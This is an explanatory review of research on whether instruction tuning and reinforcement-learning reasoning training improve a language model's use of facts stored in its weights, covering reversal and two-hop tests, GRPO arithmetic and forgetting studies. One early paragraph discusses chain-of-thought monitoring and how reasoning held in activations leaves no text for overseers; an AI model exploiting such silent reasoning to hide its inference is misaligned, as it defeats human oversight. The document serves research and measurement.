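# Does instruction tuning or reasoning training improve a language model's use of knowledge held only in its weights?

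## What is compared, and on which tests

Out-of-context reasoning is a language model's ability to reach a conclusion from facts stored in its weights (the numbers that training adjusts) when neither the facts nor the reasoning steps appear in its context window, which holds the prompt and whatever the model has written since. Models learn most of their facts during pre-training, a long first stage in which they learn to predict text. Developers then train them to follow requests and, in many recent systems, to write out long reasoning before answering. Scores on many tests rise with this later training, but the rise alone doesn't show whether a model has become better at using its stored facts or only better at working out answers in writing.

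*Out-of-Context Reasoning (OOCR) in LLMs*, a primer by Evans (2026), illustrates the difference between answering immediately and reasoning in writing first. Its example question is who won the literature Nobel in the year Taylor Swift was born. A model told to answer immediately may reply only "Camilo José Cela". Without that instruction, it may write that Swift was born in 1989 and that Cela won the prize that year, so the answer is Cela. Both replies are correct, but only the longer one includes the year. To produce the short reply, the model either recalled a memorised pairing or worked out the year internally. Evans notes that experimenters often cannot tell which happened, and so looks for examples that few people will have written down.

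An immediate answer is one the model gives without first writing out steps, which papers also call latent or no-chain-of-thought answering. Thinking is any text the model writes before its answer, whether the prompt asks for it or the model has been trained to write it by default.

Researchers define out-of-context reasoning differently. Evans includes arithmetic with no written steps, and also reasoning that happens gradually over training, as when a model compresses many scattered examples into one rule. Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023) were the first to define the ability, in *Taken out of context*. By their definition, a model reasons out of context when a training document influences its output even though only someone who understands both the document and the prompt would see the link between them. They acknowledge that essentially all reasoning by language models fits this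 definition to some degree. For a question about stored knowledge, it is more useful to define the ability narrowly, as reasoning in which the facts come from the weights and the model doesn't write out its steps.

Writing out an intermediate step can help a model even when the facts are already in its weights. A transformer, the network design behind nearly all current language models, produces each token (a word or a piece of one) in a single pass through a series of layers. To answer the Nobel question in one pass, the network has to find 1989 and then use it to find Cela. Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) point out in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* that this works only if the first lookup happens in an earlier layer than the second. If the laureate is stored only in layers before the one where the year is found, the model can't retrieve it in that pass. Once the model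 has written "1989", the next pass can use the year from the first layer. Thinking can therefore raise accuracy even if what the model can infer without writing stays the same.

The difference matters in practice because people who oversee AI systems read a model's thinking, or have a program read it, to catch misbehaviour. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) warn in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that this record is incomplete, because reasoning in the model's activations (the internal values of the network) leaves no text. If later training strengthens silent inference, the text will show less of what leads to an answer.

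### The three tests

All the tests require recall and something more. A model has encoded a fact if it can reproduce it in text like the passage where it first appeared. It recalls the fact if it can also produce it when asked.

The reversal test checks whether a model trained on a fact in one direction can recall it in the other. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, trained models on invented sentences such as "Uriah Hawthorne is the composer of *Abyssal Melodies*" and then asked who composed *Abyssal Melodies*. A human reader sees one fact here, but these are separate predictions for a model that learns by predicting the next word, because training on the sentence raises the probability of the title after the name, while the question requires the name after the title. Models easily reverse such a sentence when it is in the prompt, so a failure on the stored version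 does not come from ignorance of what "is" means. The test can also use real facts, for example by asking for Tom Cruise's mother and then for the son of Mary Lee Pfeiffer.

A two-hop question requires a model to combine two facts through an entity that the question does not name, called the bridge entity. Balesni and colleagues give the example of the spouse of the performer of "Imagine", where the bridge entity is John Lennon and the answer is Yoko Ono. The Nobel question is also a two-hop question, and its bridge is a year. In their experiments, Balesni and colleagues ask each two-hop question twice, once with an instruction to go step by step and once with an instruction to write only the answer. They also ask for the two facts separately. Without that check, a model that lacks one of the facts would look like a model that cannot combine them.

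In declarative generalization, a model acts on a description from its training text. Berglund, Stickland and colleagues trained models on statements about invented chatbots, such as that a company called Latent AI makes Pangolin and that Pangolin answers in German. They then asked the models how Latent AI's system would reply to a question about today's weather. The correct reply is in German, but the prompt contains neither "German" nor "Pangolin", the training text includes no examples of Pangolin's replies, and the model may not write out its reasoning. In an easier version, the prompt names the chatbot, so the model needs only the statement that Pangolin answers in German.

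### The order of training

Most developers publish only the finished model. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, released the training data and the saved weights, or checkpoints, from every stage of their models' training, which makes Olmo 3 a convenient example. Its pre-training used as many as 5.9 trillion tokens. Two shorter stages followed, one of 100 billion tokens weighted towards mathematics, code and question answering, and one on long documents. The result is a base model, which continues text but has not been trained to treat a question as a request. Given a question, it may answer or it may write more questions, as in an exam paper.

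Instruction tuning trains a base model to follow requests. It usually has two parts (Laubrock, 2026, *Represented but misread*). In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example dialogues. In preference training, for which direct preference optimization is a common method, it learns to favour the better of two candidate answers. Laubrock also describes the influential superficial alignment hypothesis, according to which a model learns what it knows in pre-training and later training mostly teaches format and style. If that is right, instruction tuning should do little for out-of-context reasoning beyond making the answers easier to elicit.

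Reinforcement learning on checkable answers comes next, and produces reasoning models. The Chinese company DeepSeek set out one widely copied recipe in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). For each question the model writes 16 attempts, each with its thinking and a final answer. A simple program checks the final answer, against the known result for a mathematics problem or by running test cases for code, and a second reward goes to attempts that put the thinking between the required markers. Each attempt then gets a score relative to its group:

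A = (r − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Here r is the attempt's own reward. Ignoring the format reward, if 4 of the 16 attempts are right, with reward 1, and 12 are wrong, with reward 0, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each right attempt then scores about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. The update makes the text of the right attempts, including the thinking, more likely and the text of the wrong ones less likely. No part of the reward grades the reasoning itself. If all 16 attempts are wrong, their rewards all equal the mean, so the model learns nothing from the question.

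DeepSeek trained R1-Zero in this way directly from a base model, with no instruction tuning, and its accuracy on a mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The better-known R1 went through supervised training on a few thousand readable examples of reasoning, then reinforcement learning, then another supervised round that mixed reasoning with ordinary requests, and finally a round of reinforcement learning that also rewarded helpful and harmless replies.

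Distillation is a cheaper way to make a model that reasons at length. A smaller model learns, by supervised training alone, to imitate the written reasoning of a larger one. According to *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026), DeepSeek made its R1-Distill family this way from existing Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 models, using about 800,000 R1-curated samples for the Qwen versions and no reinforcement learning on the small models. A distilled model therefore writes like a reasoning model but hasn't learned by trial and error. Comparisons should label the two separately, because *Reinforcement Learning Improves Traversal of Parametric Knowledge in LLMs* (Zhang, Kaniselvan and colleagues, 2025) finds that distilled models often recall facts less well than reasoning models do.

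### Measuring a change

To find out what a training stage did, an experimenter needs the checkpoints from before and after it, and the accuracy of each with immediate answers and with thinking. The figures in this table are invented.

| | Immediate answer | With thinking | What thinking adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the stage | 20% | 30% | 10 points |
| After the stage | 22% | 55% | 33 points |
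| Change | +2 points | +25 points | +23 points |

The stage nearly doubled the model's accuracy on questions about stored facts when it was tested with thinking, but its immediate answers hardly changed. Almost all of the gain is therefore explicit, meaning that it appears only when the model writes before answering. Testing only with thinking would show the same 25-point gain if the immediate score had risen from 20% to 45% while the score with thinking rose from 30% to 55%. In that case, thinking would add 10 points both before and after the stage, so none of the gain would be explicit.

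With 500 questions, each accuracy in the immediate column has a standard error of about 1.8 points, and the difference between them has a standard error of about 2.6 points, treating the two runs as independent. Chance could therefore easily produce the 2-point gain, but not a gain of 25 points.

The four accuracies all concern facts from pre-training, and an experimenter seldom knows how those facts appeared there. Most developers keep their training data private, and even with public data such as Olmo 3's, it is hard to search trillions of tokens for every passage that might give an answer away. The two facts behind a two-hop question may have appeared together on thousands of pages, or one of those pages may have stated the answer. The experimenter therefore also teaches both checkpoints the same invented facts by fine-tuning, a short extra round of training on chosen text, and compares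 what each can infer from them. Balesni and colleagues offer a design for the teaching. They invented 693 triples, such as one in which Russ is married to Hay and Hay was born in a city called Showing, and trained models on the single facts, with every question in 30 wordings. For 450 of the triples they also trained on the two-hop question (in which city was Russ's spouse born?), so that the models could learn to combine facts. They held back the two-hop questions for the other 243 as the test. The models cannot have memorized the answers to those questions, because the facts did not exist before the fine-tuning.

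The other four quantities measure how well a checkpoint uses facts it already holds, while this one measures how well it stores new facts in a form that supports inference. A training stage could improve one ability without the other. However, published experiments seldom teach facts to both base and tuned models. Balesni and colleagues taught facts to instruction-tuned models only, and both teams led by Berglund taught theirs to base models.

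The two checkpoints must also have learned the taught facts equally well. Suppose one recalls 95% of the single facts after fine-tuning and the other 70%. If the misses are random, the first recalls both facts needed for about 90% of the two-hop questions, and the second for only 49%. This difference in recall alone would produce a large gap in two-hop accuracy.

"Accuracy" hides a choice as well. Models usually draw their answers at random from a probability distribution, so the same model may get the same question right on one attempt and wrong on the next. Let p be the chance that a single answer is right. If the samples are independent, the chance that at least one of k samples is right is

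pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If a model answers a question correctly one time in ten (p = 0.1), its chance of at least one correct answer in 16 attempts (k = 16) is 1 − 0.9^16, or about 81%. Pass@k on a whole test is the share of questions with at least one correct answer in k attempts, and it depends on how p varies between questions. If p is 0.1 for every question, pass@16 is about 81%. If p is 0.2 for half the questions and zero for the rest, average accuracy is still 10%, but pass@16 is about 49%.

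A high pass@k with a low p, the chance that a single attempt is right, suggests that the model can produce the answer but seldom does. Reinforcement learning is well suited to fixing this because it rewards the occasional right attempt. But at p = 0.001, a group of 16 attempts contains a right one less than 2% of the time, so there is seldom anything to reward. Pass@k is useless where guessing works, since blind guessing on a question with four options gives a pass@16 of 99%. Zhang and colleagues, who use multiple-choice questions in two of their three main tests, take the most frequent answer over three runs instead of using pass@k, because they want to measure reliable access to a fact rather than the limit of what a model knows. A model with p = 0.1 would score 10% on single attempts and 81% on pass@16, but under 3% if at least two of three attempts must be right. Figures from two papers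 are therefore comparable only if they use the same rule.

### Where comparisons go wrong

The most common problem with comparing a released pair of models is that they differ in more than one training stage. An "instruct" model and a "reasoning" model from the same developer often share little beyond a base model. Zhang and colleagues say that their comparisons of released pairs are observational and do not isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, so they run separate controlled training experiments to isolate it. Open models can have the same problem. Ettinger and colleagues deliberately put instruction data and thinking traces into the second stage of Olmo 3's base training, so the base model has already been trained on some of what instruction tuning teaches. Their Instruct model also went through reinforcement learning on checkable answers, so comparing it with Think does not test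 the effect of adding that training. Cleaner comparisons are between successive checkpoints of the Think model, or between the base model and the RL-Zero versions, which the team trained from it by reinforcement learning alone.

Many current models let the user turn thinking off. Comparing the same weights with thinking on and off, along a row of the table above, shows what thinking adds for that one model. Measuring the effect of a training stage requires a comparison down a column, with the earlier weights. The model with thinking off can't stand in for those earlier weights, because reinforcement learning alters the same weights that produce immediate answers and may make those answers better or worse. Prompting for the answer only is an even weaker control, because a reasoning model can comply in its final reply after thinking at length. An experimenter who wants immediate answers has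 to check that the model wrote nothing first.

Base models may fail to answer in the expected format. A grader that looks for a short name will mark a rambling continuation wrong even if the model has encoded the fact, and instruction tuning will then seem to have improved the model's knowledge when it has only improved the format of its answers. One common remedy is to put a few solved examples in the prompt, so that an answer is the natural continuation. Another is to skip generation and compute the probability the model assigns to the correct answer, as Berglund, Tong and colleagues did when they tested the Llama-1 base models on celebrities and their parents.

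They had turned to base models because GPT-4's later training may have taught it to withhold information about individuals. A refusal to name someone's son gets the same score as not knowing the name, so instruction tuning can lower measured recall even if the model still knows the facts.

An immediate answer also doesn't always show what the network has worked out. Laubrock trained linear probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal states, on six base models and their post-trained versions. For statements containing a negation, the probes separated true from false almost perfectly in every model, yet several base models answered poorly when asked, and post-training repaired their answers. When the task was to judge whether an AI had written a German text, post-training made answers less accurate on average. The repaired answers would count as a gain in the immediate column, although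 the probes had found the information in the base models too. A better immediate score is therefore evidence that the training stage improved the answers a model gives without written steps, but a probe or a test on taught facts is needed to determine whether the inference behind those answers also improved.

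## Base models against their instruction-tuned versions

A model's average score can stay the same through a training stage while many of its individual answers change. Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, therefore compared nearly 30 models with their earlier checkpoints one question at a time. They counted questions that went from right to wrong as forgetting and those that went from wrong to right as backward transfer. The two offset each other in an average, but recalling one US president's name doesn't make up for losing another's.

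### Counting losses and gains

Suppose a base model and its instruction-tuned version take a test of 100 multiple-choice questions with four options each, half on history and half on algebra.

| | Right before | Right to wrong | Wrong to right | Right after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| History (50) | 40 | 10 | 1 | 31 |
| Algebra (50) | 30 | 2 | 11 | 39 |
| All (100) | 70 | 12 | 12 | 70 |

The base and tuned models both score 70% on average, but the tuned model misses a quarter of the history questions that the base model got right. Gains in algebra offset this loss, so the average doesn't change.

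Some of these changes are luck. Harmon and colleagues assume that a model either knows an answer or picks at random among the k options. Random picks produce one right answer for every k − 1 wrong ones, so a model with accuracy a has guessed correctly on a share (1 − a)/(k − 1) of the questions. Their estimate of the losses that come from chance is

chance losses = (1 − a_before)/(k − 1) × (1 − a_after)

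In the example, 30 wrong answers imply 10 lucky guesses. The tuned model gets 30% of the test wrong, so chance losses are an estimated 0.10 × 0.30 = 3% of questions, which leaves a corrected loss of 9%. Estimated chance gains are also 3%, so the corrected gain is 9% too, and the difference between gains and losses still equals the change in average accuracy.

This correction looks too small. Suppose a model knows 60 of the 100 answers and guesses the other 40 afresh each time, and its knowledge has not changed between tests. On average it guesses 10 of the 40 right the first time and misses three quarters of those 10 the second time, which makes 7.5 losses. The formula removes only 3 because it uses the error rate on the whole test (30%) instead of the error rate on guessed questions (75%). The other 4.5 points would be counted as forgetting. Harmon and colleagues checked their figures against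 a stricter count, restricted to questions on which two runs of the same model agree, and the two measures correlated strongly. But they could correlate strongly even if the corrected figures were too high by a constant amount, so a corrected loss of a few percent is weak evidence that a model has lost any knowledge.

### Losses and gains by type of training

The team divided 18 public benchmarks into nearly 100 smaller tests and ran each at least three times. Many of the tests come from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on school and professional subjects such as geography and virology. To study instruction tuning, they compared Llama 3.1 8B and several sizes of Qwen2.5 and Qwen2.5-Coder with their Instruct versions. To study reasoning training, they used QwQ-32B, a reasoning model built on Qwen2.5, and DeepSeek's distilled models, among others. Llama allows the most direct comparison because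 its Instruct version and DeepSeek's distilled version start from the same base model. The table gives corrected losses and gains for these two versions, as percentages of the questions in each group.

| Question group | Instruct: lost | Instruct: gained | Distilled: lost | Distilled: gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Culture | 25.3 | 3.9 | 29.0 | 2.8 |
| Knowledge | 20.6 | 10.8 | 11.7 | 10.8 |
| Liberal arts | 7.6 | 9.8 | 9.4 | 10.3 |
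| Science and technology | 5.9 | 15.1 | 6.4 | 19.3 |
| Mathematics, multiple choice | 7.3 | 19.3 | 3.3 | 35.0 |
| Mathematics, written answer | 1.6 | 11.8 | 0.6 | 49.2 |
| Overall | 10.8 | 11.4 | 9.3 | 15.4 |

Instruction tuning affected Llama much as in the invented example. The model lost about 11% of the answers and gained about as many, so its average accuracy changed by roughly half a point.

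The gains are largest in mathematics, and reasoning training produces far more of them than instruction tuning. The distilled Llama newly solved almost half of the written-answer problems. QwQ-32B gained 54.8% on the same group over its base model, but on the knowledge group it lost 13.2% and gained only 9.0%. Instruction tuning had a similar pattern in Qwen2.5-32B, which lost 15.3% and gained 7.7% on knowledge but lost 4.5% and gained 15.9% on multiple-choice mathematics. Across the Qwen2.5 models, overall losses fell slightly with size, from 8.5% at 3 billion parameters to 6.7% at 32 billion.

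The knowledge group is a poor measure of stored facts. It contains two MMLU subjects, "global facts" and "miscellaneous", but also tests of counting objects and understanding short stories, both of which supply the needed information in the prompt. The culture group consists of a sports test, which does draw on stored facts, and a film recommendation test, which partly depends on taste. On these tests, the base models saw worked examples and the tuned models saw none, so a tuned model could lose points just because it hadn't seen what kind of answer was expected.

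Liberal arts and science are better evidence, since they consist almost entirely of MMLU subjects such as history, law and medicine. After instruction tuning, Llama lost 7.6% of the answers in liberal arts and 5.9% in science. By the arithmetic above, a Llama model with unchanged knowledge would show a loss of 4 to 5 points in each group if it guessed afresh each time, so much of the apparent forgetting may be noise.

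The gains in these two groups don't establish better recall either. The prompt told tuned models to think step by step. Base models also reasoned in writing on most tests, by imitating the worked examples, but on MMLU they answered immediately. Either the training or the chance to reason first could therefore explain a gain on MMLU. Losses on MMLU are somewhat more informative, because they occurred even though the tuned model could reason first.

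Some developers add reasoning training to a model that has already had instruction tuning, and the results depend heavily on the data. The 32-billion-parameter version of s1.1, trained on a small set of reasoning examples, lost 3.9% of its answers and gained 6.2% overall, with a gain of 32.2% on written-answer mathematics. A 7-billion-parameter model that Nvidia trained on a large amount of reasoning about code lost 17.7% and gained 6.7%. Part of that loss came from formatting, because the model gave the number instead of the letter when the options were numbers and sometimes put its answer inside Python code. Harmon and colleagues had another language model extract the answers to reduce such errors. They found no systematic difference between supervised training and reinforcement learning, and the breadth of the training data seemed to matter more.

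### When a base model is not trying to answer

Prompt format can also make a base model seem to know less than it does. Harmon and colleagues first tested models with extra pre-training on code using the same zero-shot prompts (no worked examples) as the tuned models. The code models seemed to have forgotten a great deal, but most of the loss disappeared with few-shot prompts, which put a few solved examples before the question. Without those examples, a code model asked about a US president might reply and then write a program, with the answer somewhere in the output.

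Chan, Zhao and Gaizauskas (2025), in *Position*, raise a more basic objection. Pre-training rewards a model for likely text, and likely text is not always correct. A textbook may follow a multiple-choice question with "C" and then explain why C is a common mistake. If a base model continues a question this way, a grader that reads only the first letter will record an error, although the full continuation is sound teaching. A wrong answer may therefore show that the model can't work out the right one, or only that it was not answering the question. Chan and colleagues call this ambiguity the instruction-following confound.

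Chan and colleagues gave 13 base models prompts such as "If Ann had lunch, then Sam made dinner. Ann had lunch. Therefore,". The conclusion that Sam made dinner is valid. In a second version, the middle sentence was "Sam made dinner", and concluding that Ann had lunch is a fallacy. Across 7,600 prompts of each kind, most of the models usually completed both in the same way, by naming the person not yet repeated and copying the words that had followed that name. Copying explains both results, but a researcher who saw only the first kind of prompt could mistake it for logical reasoning, and one who saw only the second could mistake it for a reasoning bias. Chan and colleagues recommend that researchers study reasoning mainly in instruction-tuned models.

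The objection is weaker for stored facts. Most text that begins "The capital of Australia is" goes on to state the capital, so the most likely continuation is usually the correct answer. But the wording of the prompt still matters. In *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) taught small models invented capitals as plain sentences. The models could complete those sentences but scored 0.0% when the prompt was a list entry such as "- Capital of X:". Models that had first seen other facts in five different forms scored 97.7% after the same teaching. A base model that fails on one wording may therefore still hold the fact.

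Zero-shot prompts can also put the tuned model at a disadvantage. *Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?* (Munjal, Christophe and colleagues, 2026) compared eight base models with their tuned versions. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, the base version of Llama 3 70B scored 90.8% zero-shot and the tuned version 58.2%. With eight worked examples, they scored 95.4% and 91.5%. The tuned model could clearly do the arithmetic, so the zero-shot gap is weak evidence about its ability. On MedCalc, a set of clinical calculations, the base version led zero-shot in six of the eight pairs.

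Unequal sampling probably produced some of this difference. The scores are pass@20, which counts a question as correct if any of 20 attempts is right. For base models, Munjal and colleagues started one answer from each of the 20 most likely first tokens, so the attempts differed. For tuned models, they sampled 20 times at a temperature of 0.05, which makes the answers nearly identical, so these models had little more than one effective attempt per question. They leave a comparison with identical sampling to future work. The MedCalc results also appear to contain a copying error, because the base versions of two unrelated models have the same score, to two decimals, in six of seven categories.

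The experiment tests mathematics. A GSM8K problem states all the quantities it needs, and the models write out their reasoning. MedCalc may also require the model to recall a formula, but the benchmark doesn't test that recall separately. The results show how much the prompt and the sampling can change the gap between a base model and its tuned version, but not which one recalls facts better.

### Recall of single facts

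The most direct test comes from a competition in which models fill gaps in a database of facts without search or fine-tuning. Khalil and Mourad (2026), in *The Instruction Tax on Factual Recall*, asked models for the areas of 100 places such as lakes. They took each model's most frequent answer over 8 to 12 samples and counted it as right if it was within 5% of the true value. They queried the base models with unfinished sentences that lacked only the number, which left no room for written reasoning. They queried the tuned models both with those same sentences and through their usual chat format.

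| Model | Base, sentence | Tuned, chat | Tuned, sentence | Right answer in any sample (base, tuned in chat) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 88% | 59% | 58% | 95%, 69% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 72% | 37% | 32% | 84%, 47% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 72% | 64% | 64% | 82%, 77% |
| Mistral Nemo | 71% | 63% | 66% | 90%, 87% |

The base model leads in all four pairs, but the evidence is strong only for Gemma 3. With 100 questions per model and the two runs treated as independent, an 8-point gap has a standard error of nearly 7 points, so chance could explain the last two rows. The 29-point gap for Gemma 3 27B is about five times its standard error. Khalil and Mourad also chose each model's best wording on the same 100 questions used for scoring, which inflates the scores, especially for a model sensitive to wording. Their full competition entry eases this concern somewhat. On 475 test questions about six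 kinds of fact, the system built on the Gemma 3 27B base model scored 0.684, while a version built on the tuned model, with detailed instructions and worked examples, scored 0.568. The base system led on all six, by 1 point for countries' neighbours and by 20 points for areas.

Khalil and Mourad conclude that the tuned Gemma 3 forgot facts it had learned, because the right answer often appeared in none of its samples. This doesn't establish forgetting, because a fact may still be in the weights but have too low a probability to appear in the samples. If a model gives the right answer 5% of the time, 12 samples will all miss it in 54% of cases (0.95^12).

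This evidence doesn't show that instruction tuning improves immediate recall of single facts once the base model gets a suitable prompt. Tuning does make facts easier to ask for, which helps users, and Harmon and colleagues attribute much of the improvement they measured to this. Some tuning also makes recall markedly worse, at least for numerical facts. Model size doesn't explain the damage, since Gemma 2 and Gemma 3 both come in a 27-billion-parameter version and only Gemma 3 shows a large loss. This loss is hard to reconcile with the superficial alignment hypothesis. If tuning changed only the style of answers, the tuned Gemma 3 should recover most of its recall when the prompt leaves only a number to fill in, but it scores no better there than in chat.

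### What a fair comparison needs

In a few-shot prompt, both versions should get the same examples. Harmon and colleagues gave examples only to base models, but Munjal and colleagues found that a tuned model can gain more than 30 points from them. Chan and colleagues point out that a model may also copy superficial features of the examples, such as how often each option is correct. An experimenter can limit this by varying the examples and making each option correct equally often.

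Likelihood scoring adds up the log-probabilities that the model assigns to each token of the correct answer, does the same for wrong candidates, and ranks the totals. Jang and colleagues ranked the correct capital against 2,000 candidates this way. Ranking is safer than comparing raw probabilities across the two versions, because tuning can make a model more or less confident in everything it writes. But long names tend to score lower than short ones, and a city with two common names splits its probability between them. A tuned model in its chat format may also tend to begin with "The capital is", which lowers the score of the bare name, so the prompt should end where the name would naturally come next.

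Multiple choice avoids most problems of format but tests recognition, which is easier than producing the answer unprompted. *Decomposing Factual Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026) has a useful design, although it studies how easily models abandon correct answers under pressure. It gives 56 base and tuned models a choice between the correct answer and one plausible wrong one, using the chat format for tuned models that have one. It tests each model only on questions that it answered correctly at least once in 20 free attempts, so that lucky guesses on facts the model lacks don't count as knowledge. To compare recall, this filter would have to keep the same questions for both versions. Otherwise, a fact that tuning had made unreachable would drop out of the tuned model's test and not count as a loss.

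## Reinforcement learning on answers given without reasoning

A tuned model may hold facts that it almost never produces when asked, and the tuned Gemma 3 is a possible example. In *Beyond Reasoning*, Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026) tried to bring out such facts with reinforcement learning. Developers use it mostly to improve long written reasoning, but Yang and colleagues had models answer factual questions without writing any reasoning and rewarded them only for correct answers.

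### Design

The team started from three instruction-tuned models, Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 2 7B and Qwen2.5 7B, which they call "base", meaning before reinforcement learning. They prompted the models to answer with a single entity, as concisely as possible. The questions came from four public sets: TriviaQA, Natural Questions (real Google searches with answers from Wikipedia), PopQA (which includes many obscure subjects) and SimpleQA (which is hard even for large models). They trained each model on one set at a time, using 10,000 questions from TriviaQA or Natural Questions, 5,000 from PopQA or 2,000 from SimpleQA.

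To stop models from scoring well by memorising training answers, the team removed test questions that asked for a fact already in the training set. They used a similarity search to find the closest training questions to each test question, and a larger model, Qwen2.5 72B, to check whether any asked for the same fact. This cut the Natural Questions test from 3,610 questions to 3,300. The filter doesn't remove questions about closely related facts, so a question about who wrote *Harry Potter* stays in the test even if the training set asks who created Hermione Granger. This overlap probably matters little on Natural Questions, because ordinary supervised training on the same questions would also have benefited from it, but gained almost nothing there.

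Qwen2.5 72B also judged each answer against the reference answer, giving 1 for right and 0 for wrong. When the team instead rewarded only exact matches, accuracy on Natural Questions rose by 1 to 4 points, because correct answers that were worded differently earned nothing.

The same judge graded the final test, so the team checked it against human graders on 200 answers, half from before training and half from after. The judge accepted no answer that the humans rejected, so there was no sign that the model had learned to pass off wrong answers as correct. But the judge rejected 11 of the 56 correct answers from before training and only 5 of the 64 from after. Accuracy on this sample therefore rose 14 points by the judge's marks but only 8 by the humans'. The sample is small, but it suggests that part of the measured gain comes from wording that the judge recognises more easily. *Improving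 Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (Ma and Hewitt, 2026) reports a larger effect of this kind in a 20-billion-parameter model trained on TriviaQA with thinking allowed. That model gained 27.1 points by exact match but only 9.9 by a looser measure.

### The algorithm

Yang and colleagues trained with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the algorithm that produces the group scores described above for DeepSeek-R1. In each round, the model first samples five answers to the same question at a temperature of 1, meaning that it picks each token with the probability it assigns to that token. The judge then marks each answer 1 or 0.

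Next, the training program works out each answer's group score, or advantage. With right-or-wrong rewards, it depends only on the share s of right answers in the group:

A_right = √((1 − s)/s)

A_wrong = −√(s/(1 − s))

| Right answers out of 5 | Advantage of each right answer | Advantage of each wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 0 |
| 1 | +2.00 | −0.50 |
| 2 | +1.22 | −0.82 |
| 3 | +0.82 | −1.22 |
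| 4 | +0.50 | −2.00 |
| 5 | 0 | none |

When only one answer in a group is right, training reinforces it four times as strongly as it reinforces each right answer in a group with only one wrong answer. The model learns as little from a group of all right answers as from a group of all wrong ones.

Finally, the training program adjusts the weights to increase this quantity, averaged over the answers:

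min(ρA, clip(ρ, 0.8, 1.2) × A) − 0.001 × KL

ρ is the probability of the answer under the new weights divided by its probability when the model sampled it, and "clip" holds ρ between 0.8 and 1.2. If the model gave a right answer with a probability of 10%, the formula gives no incentive to raise that probability above 12% in that round. KL measures how far the model has moved from a reference model, normally its own starting point, and its weight of 0.001 restrains that movement only mildly. In practice, training programs apply the formula to each token rather than to the whole answer.

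Proximal policy optimization (PPO), an older algorithm, needs a second network to predict the reward. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) notes that this network is typically as large as the model being trained. GRPO uses the group's average reward instead. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that GRPO often runs with far more than five samples per prompt, because an answer's advantage depends entirely on the other answers in its group. The choice of algorithm made little difference here, since PPO came within 2 points of GRPO on Natural Questions for all three models.

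### Accuracy on unseen questions

Yang and colleagues compared reinforcement learning with three other ways of training on the same questions. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model on the reference answers. In rejection fine-tuning, the model samples five answers to each question, trains on one of the correct ones, and repeats this for up to 15 rounds. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the model to prefer the reference answer to its own most common wrong answer, with the pairs fixed in advance. The table shows each model's accuracy, in percent, on the test questions when it gives its most likely answer.

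| Model and test | Before | Supervised | Rejection | DPO | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, TriviaQA | 63.54 | 62.35 | 65.21 | 64.40 | 69.89 |
| Llama, Natural Questions | 30.15 | 29.45 | 36.70 | 30.48 | 46.39 |
| Llama, PopQA | 23.52 | 29.52 | 27.75 | 24.49 | 31.44 |
| Llama, SimpleQA | 5.43 | 5.43 | 5.52 | 5.11 | 4.74 |
| OLMo, TriviaQA | 54.86 | 57.67 | 59.63 | 55.62 | 65.85 |
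| OLMo, Natural Questions | 22.79 | 25.39 | 25.33 | 23.06 | 36.91 |
| OLMo, PopQA | 21.07 | 25.74 | 25.93 | 21.28 | 27.48 |
| OLMo, SimpleQA | 3.56 | 3.88 | 3.65 | 3.88 | 4.33 |
| Qwen, TriviaQA | 49.39 | 51.79 | 53.65 | 52.43 | 59.94 |
| Qwen, Natural Questions | 21.42 | 23.67 | 27.03 | 22.94 | 34.12 |
| Qwen, PopQA | 16.96 | 22.07 | 21.16 | 17.82 | 22.27 |
| Qwen, SimpleQA | 4.15 | 3.97 | 4.01 | 4.15 | 3.88 |

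Reinforcement learning raised accuracy by about 10 points on average across the datasets other than SimpleQA, and by 13 to 16 points on Natural Questions. It beat the other methods by a wide margin on TriviaQA and Natural Questions but by a small one on PopQA, where supervised fine-tuning did almost as well for Qwen.

On Natural Questions, supervised fine-tuning soon fitted the training questions without improving much on others. Yang and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning does better because the model trains on answers it has just produced and is penalized for wrong ones. Rejection fine-tuning has only the first feature and DPO only the second. This explanation is reasonable, but the methods also differ in other ways. For instance, rejection fine-tuning draws new answers only once per pass through the data, while GRPO draws them for every batch.

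Extra computation when answering didn't bring the original models level with the trained ones. Taking the most common of 32 answers barely helped. Asking the original models to think step by step helped more, though unevenly, and they still scored lower than the trained models' immediate answers on all nine combinations of model and test outside SimpleQA.

Larger models also improved on Natural Questions. Qwen2.5 went from 25.24% to 41.88% at 14 billion parameters, from 27.94% to 42.06% at 32 billion and from 34.64% to 49.61% at 72 billion. The trained 7-billion model, at 34.12%, nearly matches the 72-billion model before this training.

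A model trained on one question set usually improved on the others too, except on SimpleQA. Transfer from a less similar task looks much weaker. *From Storage to Access* (Ying, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested a baseline that, like this method, uses GRPO with a 72-billion-parameter judge, but trains on questions that require several facts, with related facts in the prompt. After this training, Qwen2.5 7B went from 28.7% to 28.5% on Natural Questions and from 51.6% to 52.0% on TriviaQA. When the prompt supplies facts, training may do less to teach a model to draw on its weights.

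### Answers already within reach

A model can't have learned the answer to an unseen question from the training set, so the gain must have another source. Yang and colleagues looked for it by measuring how accessible each answer was before training. They sampled 128 answers to each question from the original model, with the same settings as in training, and counted the correct ones. They then took the test questions that the original model got wrong under greedy decoding, which picks the most likely token at each step, and counted how many the trained model got right.

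The repair rate rises steeply with accessibility. Training repaired about 52% of questions with 9 to 16 correct samples out of 128, and about 84% of those with 65 or more. It repaired 6% to 13% of questions even when none of the 128 samples was correct, depending on the model.

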